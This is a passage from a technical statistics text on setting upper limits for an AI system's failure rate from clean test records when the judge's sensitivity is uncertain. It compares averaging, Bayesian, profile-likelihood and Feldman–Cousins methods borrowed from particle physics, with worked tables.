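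Cutting the Gaussian off at zero restores a solution here too, but creates another problem. Removing the lower tail raises the mean, so the convexity argument no longer applies. With a σ of 100% before the cut, the mean sensitivity is 1.29 times the nominal value. An evaluator who used this distribution carelessly could lower her limit by claiming more uncertainty about the sensitivity. The zero-hit limit on s rises to about 3.59 at a σ of 90%, then falls to 3.56 at 100% and 2.70 at 200%.

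Cousins and colleagues, writing about uncertain backgrounds, say that if truncating the Gaussian makes a material difference, the Gaussian may be the wrong model, and they suggest a distribution that goes to zero at the origin. The Particle Data Group (2026) also considers a log-normal or gamma distribution more natural than a truncated Gaussian for a quantity that cannot be negative. Linnemann (2000), in *Upper Limits and Priors*, chooses the distribution according to the source of the uncertainty. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the sensitivity is Gaussian, suits errors that multiply, such as those of a test with several stages. A gamma distribution arises when the sensitivity is estimated from a Poisson count, and a Beta distribution when it is estimated from detections in a fixed number of controls.

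The gamma distribution has the advantage of a closed form. With mean 1 and shape parameter k = 1/σ², the average of exp(−s·x) is (1 + s/k)^(−k), and setting this to 0.10 gives

s = k·(10^(1/k) − 1).

As σ shrinks, k grows and the limit approaches ln 10. The next table compares the zero-hit limits for three shapes. The log-normal values come from numerical integration with the mean held at 1.

| σ | Gaussian cut off at zero | Log-normal | Gamma |
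|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 2.42 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 30% | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 3.17 | 2.96 | 3.11 |
| 100% | 3.56 | 4.82 | 9.00 |

Up to a σ of 20%, the evaluator can use whichever of the three distributions is convenient. At 100%, the highest limit is two and a half times the lowest, although all three have the same nominal value and stated σ. The limits differ because the distributions put different weights on sensitivities close to zero, and a handful of controls provides almost no information about what that weight should be.

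If the sensitivity comes from m detections in M controls, the evaluator can use the Beta posterior instead of choosing a shape. The average chance of a clean record is then ₁F₁(m + 1; M + 2; −N·r), a confluent hypergeometric function available in standard numerical libraries. When the judge detects most of the controls, the Beta distribution has its longer tail on the low side and the gamma on the high side, so the Beta limit is higher for the same σ. For four detections in five controls, with a σ of 22%, s is 2.47 with the Beta and 2.44 with the gamma. For one detection in three controls, s is 3.44 with the Beta and 3.11 with the gamma.

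### The fully Bayesian limit

A Bayesian gives the failure rate r a prior distribution, as well as the sensitivity ε, combines both priors with the data, integrates over ε, and reports the value of r below which 90% of the posterior probability lies. Physicists still set limits much like this. *Observation of Λc⁺ → nπ⁺η and search for Λc⁺ → na₀(980)⁺* (2026) searches for a rare decay, smears the likelihood to account for multiplicative uncertainties, and sets the limit where the integral of the likelihood reaches 90% of its total area.

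Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) worked out the case of a flat prior on the rate and a gamma distribution for the sensitivity in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*. With σ at 10% and no false alarms, their 90% limits on s are 2.35, 3.99 and 5.47 for zero, one and two hits. The expected number of false alarms doesn't affect the limit for zero hits, because if nothing was flagged, there were no false alarms.

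These limits are a little higher than the Cousins–Highland ones, and for zero hits it is easy to see why. With a flat prior, the posterior density of r is proportional to the average of exp(−N·r·ε). Integrating over all rates above a candidate limit U brings down a factor of 1/ε, so U has to satisfy

average of [exp(−N·U·ε)/ε] / average of [1/ε] = 0.10.

This is the Cousins–Highland equation with π(ε) reweighted by 1/ε. The reweighting favours low sensitivities, so the Bayesian limit is never below the Cousins–Highland one. Linnemann, comparing the two numerically, also found the Cousins–Highland limits lower. For a gamma distribution the reweighting reduces the shape parameter by one, and the zero-hit limit becomes

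s = k·(10^(1/(k − 1)) − 1).

At a σ of 20% this gives 2.52, and at 50% it gives 4.62, compared with 2.41 and 3.11 from averaging alone.

For a Beta posterior, the reweighting has the same effect as removing one detected control. The table applies this to 10,000 trials without a hit, with failure rates in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Controls detected | Mean sensitivity | σ | Limit if the mean were exact | Cousins–Highland | Fully Bayesian |
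|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.86 | 8.3% | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 22% | 3.22 | 3.46 | 3.83 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 50% | 5.76 | 8.60 | 27.9 |

With 20 controls, the choice of method hardly matters. With three, the Bayesian limit is more than three times the Cousins–Highland one.

A good argument for the higher number does not depend on the flat prior. Heinrich and colleagues treat the number m of detected controls as a Poisson count with mean κ·ε, where κ is known. The number of hits has mean N·r·ε. Among all the hits and detected controls, each is a hit with probability N·r/(N·r + κ), because the unknown sensitivity ε cancels. If there are no hits, all m detections are controls, which has probability [κ/(κ + N·r)]^m. Setting this to 0.10 gives N·r = κ·(10^(1/m) − 1), which is exactly the Bayesian limit for a gamma distribution with k = m + 1. The two limits agree for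 any number of hits.

This argument relies on the standard frequentist test for a ratio of two Poisson means, which Cousins and colleagues describe for uncertain backgrounds and which guarantees coverage of at least 90%. The fully Bayesian limit therefore has the same guarantee here. The Cousins–Highland limit with a uniform prior on ε is slightly lower, so the guarantee does not extend to it. For an uncertain background, however, Cousins and colleagues found that the hybrid average with a uniform prior reproduces the frequentist test exactly, so a prior that works well for one nuisance parameter need not be right for another. The result for ε also holds only approximately for an AI test with a fixed number of controls, where m is binomial.

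### When the Bayesian limit does not exist

The Bayesian equation divides by the average of 1/ε. If π(ε) puts too much weight near zero, that average is infinite, the posterior cannot be normalised, and there is no finite upper limit. For a gamma distribution, this happens when k is 1 or less, which means a σ of 100% or more. For a Beta posterior with a uniform prior, it happens when the test detects none of the controls, and a single detection is enough to avoid it. Heinrich and colleagues regard an infinite limit after zero detections as intuitively reasonable. This seems right, because if a test has never caught a known failure, a clean record on that test is no reason to believe that failures are rare.

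A Gaussian cut off at zero always fails, because its density at zero is positive however small σ is. The failure is easy to miss when σ is 10%, because the density at zero is then about 2×10⁻²² of its peak, too small to affect an ordinary numerical integration. Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2010), in *Reference priors for high energy physics*, warn that when the uncertainty is small, the unavoidable cut-offs in a computation often conceal the divergence. With σ at 50%, the density at zero is 14% of the peak, and the cut-offs start to determine the answer. Linnemann, who had previously recommended the truncated Gaussian, found that simulations still produced a limit, but it depended on luck and on where the random-number generator stopped. He came to prefer the log-normal and advised keeping the uncertainty below 30%.

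A failure rate, unlike the rate of a particle reaction, cannot exceed 1, so a flat prior between 0 and 1 always produces a finite limit, though not necessarily a useful one. Suppose an evaluator has no controls and gives the judge's sensitivity, ε, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. After 10,000 trials without a hit, her fully Bayesian 90% limit on the failure rate is about 38%. Almost all of the 10% of probability above this limit comes from cases in which failures are common and the test misses nearly all of them, and only the ceiling at 1 keeps the limit finite. With the same data and the same distribution for ε, the Cousins–Highland method gives a limit of 0.1%. Neither limit is based on any evidence about the judge.

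Changing the prior on the rate can also make the limit finite. Heinrich and colleagues show that with a prior proportional to 1/√s, the posterior can be normalised even after zero detected controls. But this prior gives more weight to low failure rates. For zero hits and a perfectly known sensitivity, it reduces the limit on s from 2.30 to 1.35. An evaluator who adopted it to avoid an infinite limit would therefore also claim more safety from every ordinary test.

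## Profiling the sensitivity, and when it agrees with averaging

For each candidate failure rate r, profiling sets the unknown sensitivity ε to the value that best fits the hits and controls together, so it needs no prior distribution for ε. The likelihood L(r, ε) is the probability of the data at a given rate and sensitivity. Its maximum over ε, for a fixed r, is the profile likelihood. Dividing by the maximum over both parameters gives the profile likelihood ratio:

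λ(r) = max over ε of L(r, ε) / max over r and ε of L(r, ε).

The ratio λ is 1 at the best-fitting rate and falls towards 0 as the fit gets worse. Physicists usually turn it into an interval using a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. In large samples, −2 ln λ at the true rate follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 2.71 only 10% of the time. A 90% interval therefore contains every rate for which −2 ln λ is at most 2.71. Cousins and Wasserman list the main conditions besides a large sample: the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, the range of possible data does not depend on the parameters, and the number of nuisance parameters does not grow with the sample.

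### The profile limit from zero hits

As before, x is the ratio of the actual sensitivity to the nominal one, and s is the expected number of true hits at the nominal sensitivity. If the controls measure x as 1 with a Gaussian error σ, the likelihood for a clean record is

L = exp(−s·x)·exp(−(x − 1)²/(2σ²)).

A high candidate rate predicts hits that never came. Lowering x explains their absence, but at the cost of a worse fit to the controls. The best compromise is x = 1 − sσ², and substituting it gives

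−2 ln λ = 2s − s²σ².

The evaluator with 10,000 clean trials has a nominal sensitivity of 0.8 and a σ of 30%. For a candidate rate of 3×10⁻⁴, s is 2.4 and the best-fitting sensitivity is 0.63. Using 0.63 instead of 0.8 raises the probability of a clean record from 9.1% to 15.2%, but multiplies the likelihood of the control results by 0.77. The product of 15.2% and 0.77 is λ = 0.118, so −2 ln λ is 4.3, which is above the threshold and excludes this rate.

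Setting −2 ln λ to 2.71 and solving for s gives the limit:

s = [1 − √(1 − 2.71σ²)] / σ².

The limit is 1.35 for a known sensitivity, 1.45 at a σ of 30% and 1.72 at 50%. Above a σ of about 61%, there is no finite limit. As the candidate rate rises, the best-fitting x falls until it reaches zero at s = 1/σ². A judge that detects no failures would produce a clean record at any failure rate, and assuming such a judge adds only 1/σ² to −2 ln λ. When σ exceeds about 0.61, this is below the threshold of 2.71, so no rate is excluded.

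With this threshold, uncertainty cannot lower the limit for any number of hits n. The best overall fit has x = 1 and s = n whatever σ is, so the denominator of λ stays the same. A larger σ reduces the penalty for every departure from x = 1, so it cannot lower the numerator. Because the threshold also stays at 2.71 whatever σ is, the interval keeps every rate it had before and may gain others. In *P Values and Nuisance Parameters*, Demortier wants any treatment of systematic uncertainty to have the same kind of monotonicity, so that for fixed data, more uncertainty weakens the evidence against a hypothesis.

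### Why the large-sample threshold fails

The limit moves in the right direction but starts too low. For a known sensitivity it is 1.35, far below the exact 90% upper limit of 2.30. At s = 1.35, a clean record still has a probability of 26%. The gap is even larger in the proper comparison. A threshold of 2.71 is meant to produce a two-sided interval with a 5% chance of error at each end, and the exact upper end of such an interval is 3.00.

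| Hits | Upper end from the 2.71 threshold | Upper end of the exact central 90% interval | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 3.00 | 55% |
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.74 | 23% |
| 2 | 5.30 | 6.30 | 16% |
| 10 | 16.1 | 17.0 | 5% |
| 100 | 117.4 | 118.1 | 0.6% |

When the count is large, the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a parabola around its peak. The parabola's curvature gives the standard deviation, and a drop of 1.35 from the peak (half of 2.71) marks 1.645 standard deviations, the correct distance for a 90% interval. With zero hits and a known sensitivity, the logarithm is the straight line −s, which peaks at the edge of the allowed range. A straight line has no curvature to give a standard deviation, so there is no reason for a drop of 1.35 to correspond to a 5% chance of error.

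If the true s is just above 1.35, the interval misses it when there are no hits, which happens 26% of the time, and when there are four or more, which happens 5% of the time. The nominal 90% interval therefore has only 69% coverage. Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, report a similar failure in problems with background, where coverage without a correction for zero counts falls below 68% for some parameter values.

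### One likelihood, two cut-offs

Averaging also gives the value λ = 0.118 in the example. If the Gaussian is not cut off at zero, the average chance of a clean record is exp(−s + σ²s²/2), which is exactly the profile likelihood ratio. The two methods therefore treat the uncertain sensitivity identically here and differ only in their thresholds. The Cousins–Highland method excludes a rate when this value is below 0.10, and profiling with the large-sample threshold excludes it when the value is below 0.26.

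*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) explains when profiling and averaging agree. Averaging over a nuisance parameter with a flat prior gives approximately the profile likelihood times a correction factor. This factor depends on the second derivative of the likelihood, and in effect measures the likelihood's width along the nuisance parameter. For a Gaussian likelihood the width is constant, so the factor cancels and the approximation is exact. With zero hits, the width in x is σ at every candidate rate.

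The agreement extends to Heinrich and colleagues' model, in which the number m of detected controls is a Poisson count with mean κ·ε. The nominal sensitivity is m/κ, and the joint likelihood of n hits and m detected controls is proportional to

sⁿ·x^(n + m)·exp(−(s + m)·x).

The best-fitting x is (n + m)/(s + m). Substituting it gives a profile likelihood proportional to

sⁿ/(s + m)^(n + m).

To average instead, the evaluator multiplies the joint likelihood by a prior and integrates over x. With a prior proportional to 1/ε, this is a standard gamma integral, and the result is again proportional to sⁿ/(s + m)^(n + m). The width of the likelihood in x is no longer constant and shrinks in proportion to the best-fitting x as s rises. The 1/ε prior exactly cancels this change. With a flat prior, the change remains and the exponent in the denominator becomes n + m + 1.

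With 25 detected controls (a σ of 20%) and no hits, both methods give the ratio (1 + s/25)^(−25). Profiling uses a threshold of 2.71, which gives a limit of 1.39, while averaging uses a cut-off of 0.10, which gives 2.41. The limits differ only because of these thresholds, so an evaluator who profiled the sensitivity but used the 0.10 cut-off would also report 2.41.

### The exact limit for a ratio of Poisson means

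For zero hits, 0.10 is more than a convenient cut-off. It also gives the exact limit from the test for a ratio of two Poisson means, in which the unknown sensitivity cancels. Given the total n + m, each event is a hit with probability p = s/(s + m), and the upper limit is the value of s at which the chance of n or fewer hits is 10%. For zero hits this gives

(1 + s/m)^(−m) = 0.10, so s = m·(10^(1/m) − 1).

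The averaged one-sided limit with a 1/ε prior equals this exact limit for any number of hits. If hits and detected controls arrive in random order, each one a hit with probability p, the number of hits before the m-th detected control has a negative binomial distribution. Averaging a Poisson count over a gamma distribution with shape m gives the same distribution here. At most n hits arrive before the m-th detected control exactly when at most n of the first n + m arrivals are hits, so the averaged probability equals the binomial probability.

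With a flat prior, the gamma distribution has shape m + 1, as if the evaluator had detected one more control than she did. The table compares the zero-hit limits on s, with the nominal sensitivity fixed at m/κ in every column.

| Detected controls | Profile, 2.71 threshold | Averaged, flat prior | Averaged, 1/ε prior (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.34 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2.33 | 2.59 |
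| 25 | 1.39 | 2.32 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Known sensitivity | 1.35 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

With four detected controls, the flat-prior limit is a quarter below the exact one. It is barely above 2.30, even though σ is about 50%, because the flat prior in effect adds a fifth detected control. This raises the mean sensitivity by a quarter, which almost cancels the increase in the limit due to uncertainty. If the true rate is just above this limit, a record with no hits occurs in 16% of repetitions with four events in total, instead of 10%.

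For an AI test with a fixed number M of controls, the formula is approximate but still works well as a hand calculation. Putting M in place of κ gives a limit on the failure rate of

r = (M/N)·(10^(1/m) − 1).

For 10,000 clean trials, the profiled upper limit is 2.73×10⁻⁴ with 18 of 20 controls detected, 3.89×10⁻⁴ with four of five, and 27×10⁻⁴ with one of three. The corresponding fully Bayesian limits, from the Beta posterior, are 2.71×10⁻⁴, 3.83×10⁻⁴ and 27.9×10⁻⁴.

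Demortier points out that conditioning on the total gives confidence intervals only when the nuisance parameter multiplies the rate. A nuisance parameter that adds to the rate, such as an uncertain number of false alarms, drops out only when the true rate is zero. Reading every flagged transcript to remove false alarms therefore also helps statistically, because it keeps the problem in the form that has an exact solution.

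Because counts are whole numbers, the exact limit usually covers more than 90% of the time. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) recommends Clopper–Pearson intervals to anyone who needs strict coverage for a given total. It also finds that the mid-P method, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome, has excellent average coverage. But mid-P is poorly suited to a safety claim based on a clean record. For 25 detected controls, it lowers the limit from 2.41 to 1.66, where the averaged chance of a clean record is still 20%.

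### Linnemann's identity for uncertain background

Physicists already knew of the link between averaging and the exact test from a different problem. An astronomer counts n_on photons with a telescope pointed at a possible source, then n_off photons with it pointed at empty sky for τ times as long. She wants to know how often background alone would produce n_on or more photons. The exact test fixes the total count and treats n_on as binomial with probability 1/(1 + τ). The hybrid method computes the Poisson probability for each possible background level and averages these probabilities over a gamma distribution.

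James Linnemann found numerically that the two answers are identical when the prior on the background is flat. Cousins and colleagues credit Hyeong Kwan Kim with the first proof and give a shorter one using the negative binomial step above. Cousins and Wasserman point out that the identity gives the flat prior a frequentist justification, although its Bayesian justification is weak.

The background needs a flat prior and the sensitivity needs a 1/ε prior because the two problems use opposite tails. The astronomer worries that the background is higher than she thinks and adds up the probabilities of n_on or more counts, while an AI evaluator worries that the sensitivity is lower than she thinks and adds up the probabilities of n or fewer hits. Cousins and colleagues recall a simpler version of this rule, in which a flat prior on a single Poisson mean μ reproduces the frequentist upper limit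 and a 1/μ prior reproduces the lower limit.

Cousins and Wasserman compare methods on three sets of counts. The table converts their results from standard deviations into the probability that background alone would produce data at least as extreme.

| On count | Off count | τ | Exact test, same as averaging | Mid-P | Profile, large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
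| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.054% | 0.030% | 0.018% |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.14% | 0.069% | 0.014% |

The large-sample formula gives the smallest probability in every case, and so the strongest apparent evidence. It differs most from the exact test when the off count is zero, by a factor of nearly ten. Some of the difference arises because the exact test overcovers at small counts. Cousins found that profiling did much better with simulated probabilities than with the large-sample formula at two points he checked.

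### The method of Rolke, López and Conrad

Rolke, López and Conrad adapted profiling to small counts while keeping the threshold of 2.71. Their model treats the event count as Poisson, the background measurement as Poisson or Gaussian, and the efficiency measurement as binomial or Gaussian. For each candidate rate, they maximise the likelihood over the background and the efficiency. The interval's limits are the rates on either side of the best fit at which −2 ln λ has risen by 2.71. Their code is available as TRolke in ROOT, the standard analysis software in particle physics.

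Rolke and colleagues treat a count of zero separately, computing the limits for one and two events and extending the straight line through them back to zero. For a known sensitivity and no false alarms, this gives 2 × 3.65 − 5.30 = 2.00. That is much better than 1.35 but still below 2.30, and the chance of a clean record when the expected count is 2.00 is 14%. They call their adjustments "rather ad-hoc" but defend them on the grounds that the adjustments only ever raise the limits and that coverage in their simulations was good. An evaluator with no false alarms and no hits can use an exact formula instead of the extrapolation.

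The limits rise with uncertainty, as the argument for a fixed threshold predicts. With five observed events and an efficiency of 0.5, Rolke and colleagues found that the upper limit rose steadily as the error on the efficiency increased from zero to 0.15. With an efficiency of 0.2, the limit was 85.9 for an error of 0.1, and there was no limit for an error of 0.15. They could not give a precise ratio of efficiency to error below which limits disappear, because it depends on the observations and the confidence level. In simulations where the true efficiency was three times its error, 8% of runs gave no limit. They advise reconsidering the Gaussian model in such cases, which is sensible because a missing limit is at least a visible warning.

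### Choosing a default

Physicists tend to profile in large part because Minuit, a fitting program from 1975, computes errors this way. Maximising over many nuisance parameters also usually takes less computing time than integrating over them. In 2011, Cowan, Cranmer, Gross and Vitells published large-sample formulas for profile likelihood ratios. Cousins remarks in *Marginalising vs Profiling of Nuisance Parameters (Physicist’s View)* (2023) that profiling then became the default even for small samples, for the sake of consistency.

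The statistician Wasserman sees no reason to average rather than profile when the sample is large and the usual conditions hold, because profile intervals are then both valid and as short as possible. Averaging with the wrong distribution can also give badly wrong results. In an example that Kyle Cranmer found and Cousins and colleagues confirmed, the expected background was 100 counts and the experimenter described her uncertainty about it with a Gaussian. Results that averaging reported as five standard deviations were really only 4.2, so false discoveries would occur more than 40 times as often as claimed. Profiling gave almost exactly the right significance in the same example.

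Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999), in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, argue for averaging, including with default priors. Edward Susko suggested computing both the averaged and profiled answers as a check. They replied that agreement would be reassuring, but that they would suspect a "bad" profile likelihood if the two answers were fairly precise and very different. Cousins supports Susko's suggestion and wants physicists to report both answers. Wasserman attributes the failures of profiling in the 1999 paper to small samples, growing numbers of nuisance parameters or other violated conditions, and he doubts that averaging fixes such failures in general.

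Berger and colleagues' diagnosis would be wrong for a clean record with 25 detected controls. The limits of 1.39 and 2.41 differ widely, but the profile and averaged likelihoods are the same function, and only the threshold is bad. An evaluator who runs both methods should therefore compare the likelihoods, or apply the same cut-off to both, before concluding that either method is at fault. Wasserman's suggestions for cases where the conditions fail include universal inference, which splits the data and guarantees coverage at any sample size. Here it would make the limit much looser. For a clean record and a known sensitivity, splitting the trials in half gives a limit of 4.61, twice the exact value.

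The diagnosis is right, however, when the judge catches every control, which AI evaluators will often see. If it catches three out of three, the likelihood for a clean record is exp(−N·r·ε)·ε³, which is largest at ε = 1 as long as N·r is below 3. Profiling therefore treats the judge as perfect. Even with the correct cut-off of 0.10, the limit after 10,000 clean trials is 2.30×10⁻⁴, the same as if the evaluator knew that the judge never missed a failure. Yet a judge that misses 63% of failures would catch all three controls 5% of the time. Averaging over the Beta posterior from a uniform prior gives 3.06×10⁻⁴, and the formula based on the ratio of Poisson means gives 3.46×10⁻⁴. With so few controls and no misses among them, the evaluator should use one of these higher limits.

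## Feldman–Cousins ordering and why its limit can fall as sensitivity grows less certain

With a one-sided upper limit, only low numbers of hits count as evidence against a high failure rate. Feldman and Cousins proposed a different ordering rule, which particle physicists widely adopted. Some upper limits calculated with this rule fall as the detector's efficiency becomes less certain.

The rule compares the probability of a count n at the candidate s with the highest probability that any allowed s could give it:

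R(n) = P(n | s) / P(n | s_best), with s_best = max(0, n − b).

Counts enter the acceptance region in decreasing order of R until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. The table shows this calculation for a candidate s of 2.44 with no false alarms.

| Hits | Probability at s = 2.44 | Probability at the best-fitting s | R | Order of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 100% | 0.087 | left out |
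| 1 | 21.3% | 36.8% | 0.578 | 4 |
| 2 | 25.9% | 27.1% | 0.959 | 1 |
| 3 | 21.1% | 22.4% | 0.942 | 2 |
| 4 | 12.9% | 19.5% | 0.659 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 17.5% | 0.358 | 5 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 16.1% | 0.159 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.9% | 14.9% | 0.060 | left out |

At s = 2.44, counts of one to six have a total probability of 90.03%. This meets the required 90% without including zero, so s = 2.44 is excluded when there are zero hits. At s = 2.43, the same counts total only 89.96%, so the region must include another count, and zero is next in the ordering. The upper limit for zero hits is therefore 2.44, compared with 2.30 for the one-sided limit. In the running example of 10,000 trials and a sensitivity of 0.8, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.05×10⁻⁴ instead of 2.88×10⁻⁴.

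Six hits enter the acceptance region before zero hits, although zero hits are more than three times as likely at this s. This is because the rule ranks each count by its probability at s divided by its highest probability at any failure rate. That highest probability is 1 for zero hits, since a failure rate of zero makes them certain, and much lower for exactly six hits.

### What the ordering solves

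An evaluator often doesn't know in advance whether she will want to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval. Suppose she reports a 90% upper limit for up to three hits and a central 90% interval for more. If the true s is 3.95, her limit is too low after zero or one hit, which happens in 9.5% of tests. Her interval lies wholly above the true value after eight or more hits, which happens in another 4.8%, so the coverage is only 86% instead of 90%.

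Feldman and Cousins call this habit flip-flopping. In their example, a physicist with a Gaussian measurement reports a limit if the result is below three standard deviations and a central interval if it is above. Coverage falls to 85% over a wide range of true values. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* describes the loss as minor, since it is about as large as the variation in coverage that whole-number counts already cause.

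The likelihood-ratio ordering removes the choice because the construction determines when the interval's lower end rises above zero. With no false alarms, this happens at the first hit. If s is below 0.105, the probability of a clean record exceeds 90%, so a single hit rules out those values. With three expected false alarms, the lower end stays at zero for up to four hits.

The second problem arises when there are fewer hits than expected false alarms. If the evaluator expects three false alarms and sees no hits, the one-sided 90% limit on the total expected count is 2.30. Subtracting the three false alarms leaves −0.70, so the interval is empty and excludes even a failure rate of zero. Feldman–Cousins intervals are never empty, because a count at or below b fits best at s = 0, where its ratio is 1 and it therefore comes first in the order. In this example, the Feldman–Cousins upper limit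 is 1.08.

That limit can still look better than the test justifies. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* gives the example of an experiment with five expected background events and two observed, for which the 90% limit is 1.73. If a better analysis cuts the expected background to 0.5 and removes both events, the limit worsens to 1.94. Feldman and Cousins knew of the problem and advise that, when the count is below the expected background, experimenters publish the limit together with the average limit that such an experiment would give if there were no signal. For two events and an expected background of 3.5, the limit is 2.7 and the average is 4.6.

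### Adding an uncertain sensitivity

Conrad, Botner and colleagues (2003), in *Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics*, combined this ordering with Cousins–Highland averaging. One of their applications was AMANDA, a neutrino telescope for which uncertainties in efficiency can reach several tens of per cent. They replaced the Poisson probability with its average over the sensitivity,

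q(n | s) = ∫ P(n | s·x + b)·g(x) dx,

where x is the ratio of the actual sensitivity to the nominal one and g is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, cut off at zero. They then used the average in both halves of the ratio:

R(n) = q(n | s) / max over s′ of q(n | s′).

Most limits rose with σ, as expected. With two background events expected and four events observed, the limit rose from 6.60 for a known efficiency to 8.95 at a σ of 40%. But when far fewer events were observed than expected from background, the limit stayed the same or fell. Hill recalculated this case in finer steps, and the table gives his 90% upper limits on s for six expected false alarms.

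| σ | 2 hits | 4 hits | 6 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 2.82 | 5.46 |
| 10% | 1.55 | 2.81 | 5.43 |
| 20% | 1.53 | 3.16 | 5.74 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 3.08 | 5.97 |
| 40% | 1.45 | 3.35 | 6.51 |
| 50% | 1.72 | 3.92 | 7.63 |

For two hits, the limit falls by 7% as σ goes from 0 to 40%. In a test with 10,000 trials and a nominal sensitivity of 0.8, an evaluator would report a limit of 1.95×10⁻⁴ if she knew her judge's sensitivity exactly, and 1.81×10⁻⁴ if she knew it only to within 40%. The limit for four hits falls twice, once at 10% and again between 20% and 30%. Even with six hits, exactly the expected number of false alarms, the limit dips slightly at 10%.

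If the system never fails and the evaluator expects six false alarms, she will see two or fewer hits in about 6% of tests, so such data are not especially rare.

A milder dip appears with fewer false alarms. For two observed events and an expected background of two, Tegenfeldt and Conrad, in *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation*, give limits of 3.91 for a known efficiency, 3.89 at a σ of 20% and 4.68 at 40%. The fall of 0.02 has no practical importance, and the earlier program of Conrad and colleagues, which worked in steps of 0.05, showed a slight rise instead. But the fall does show that the limit can drop as uncertainty grows even when the count equals the expected background.

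### How averaging moves the acceptance region

Hill traced the fall to the denominator of the ratio. For a count at or below b, the best-fitting s is zero, so there are no true hits to detect and averaging over the sensitivity doesn't change the denominator. For a higher count, the best-fitting s is positive. Averaging then spreads the expected count around its best value, which lowers the count's maximum probability, the denominator. This makes the ratio larger, so high counts move up the order and can push low counts out of the region.

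The case of two hits and six expected false alarms can be worked by hand. At a candidate s of 1.55, the expected total is 7.55, and counts of 3 to 11 enter the region first. They hold 89.8% of the probability if the sensitivity is known and about 89% if σ is 40%. Either way, one more count, 2 or 12, has to enter to reach 90%.

| Treatment of the sensitivity | R for 2 hits | R for 12 hits | Enters next |
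|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.0150 / 0.0446 = 0.336 | 0.0377 / 0.1144 = 0.329 | 2 |
| σ = 40%, both halves averaged | 0.0163 / 0.0446 = 0.365 | 0.0388 / 0.0952 = 0.408 | 12 |
| σ = 40%, only the numerator averaged | 0.0163 / 0.0446 = 0.365 | 0.0388 / 0.1144 = 0.339 | 2 |

Averaging raises both numerators a little, but the order changes because the denominator for 12 hits drops from 0.1144 to 0.0952. Now 12 enters the region before 2, the region reaches 90% without 2, and observing two hits excludes an s of 1.55. For a known sensitivity, 2 ranks ahead of 12 until s reaches 1.565. At a σ of 40%, it does so only until about 1.46. In Hill's steps of 0.01, these crossing points give the limits of 1.56 and 1.45.

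By this reasoning the limit should keep falling at 50%, yet Hill's value rises to 1.72. The rise probably comes from how the program cuts off the Gaussian at zero. At a σ of 50%, 2.3% of the Gaussian's area lies below zero. If a program removes this part without rescaling the rest, the probabilities of all counts add up to only 97.7%, and the region needs an extra count to reach 90%. A calculation done this way reproduces the 1.72. If the program rescales the rest, as Conrad and colleagues' did, the limit is about 1.40. The rise is therefore not evidence that the method corrects itself when the uncertainty is large.

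An uncertain background can have a similar effect. Giunti (1999), in *Treatment of the background error in the statistical analysis of Poisson processes*, used the same ordering rule and averaged over a background with an expected value of three events. With a standard deviation of 1.8 events, a count of zero dropped out of the acceptance region at a lower s than when the background was known. Giunti explains that the ratio for zero events is exp(−s) however uncertain the background is, while the ratios for higher counts increase with the uncertainty. The effect depends on the count. With two events and an expected background of six, Conrad and colleagues found that an uncertain background never lowered the limit, and that 40% uncertainty raised it from 1.55 to 2.64.

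### Maximising the denominator

Hill's remedy keeps the average in the numerator but puts the maximum over both s and the sensitivity in the denominator. This maximum doesn't depend on σ, so more uncertainty no longer moves high counts up the ordering. In the last row of the worked example, a count of 2 enters the acceptance region before a count of 12, and the two-hit limit stays above 1.55. Hill's limit for two hits is 1.56 when the sensitivity is known, 1.61 when σ is 40% and 1.96 when σ is 50%.

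These limits are never lower than those of Conrad and colleagues, and for six hits at a σ of 50% the limit is 9.03 instead of 7.63. One drawback appears at higher counts. A region that includes a count of 2 can stop before it reaches 12, so an evaluator who counted 12 hits would have to exclude an s of 1.55, which the other ordering would have let her keep. The ratio is also harder to interpret, because its numerator and denominator describe the sensitivity differently. For 12 hits at a σ of 40%, it cannot exceed 0.83 even at the best-fitting s.

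Cutting off the Gaussian also affects Hill's limits. If the remaining area is scaled back up to one, the two-hit limit at 50% uncertainty is about 1.60 instead of 1.96, so the limit stops rising once uncertainty passes 40%. Removing the lower tail raises the mean sensitivity by nearly 3%, which is enough here to cancel the effect of the extra uncertainty. An evaluator who uses Hill's ordering should still choose a distribution whose mean stays at the nominal sensitivity.

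### Conditioning on the observed count

Another remedy uses the fact that the number of false alarms cannot exceed the number of hits. Roe and Woodroofe, in *Improved Probability Method for Estimating Signal in the Presence of Background*, use this to keep an unusually low background from tightening the limit. Suppose three background events are expected and only one event is seen. At a signal of s = 2, the chance of one event or fewer is 4.0%, low enough on its own to exclude that value. The chance of one background event or fewer is only 19.9%, however, so most of the improbability comes from the low background. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 20.3%, and s = 2 is no longer excluded.

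Roe and Woodroofe apply the same division to every count k up to the observed n:

P(k | s + b) / P(at most n background events).

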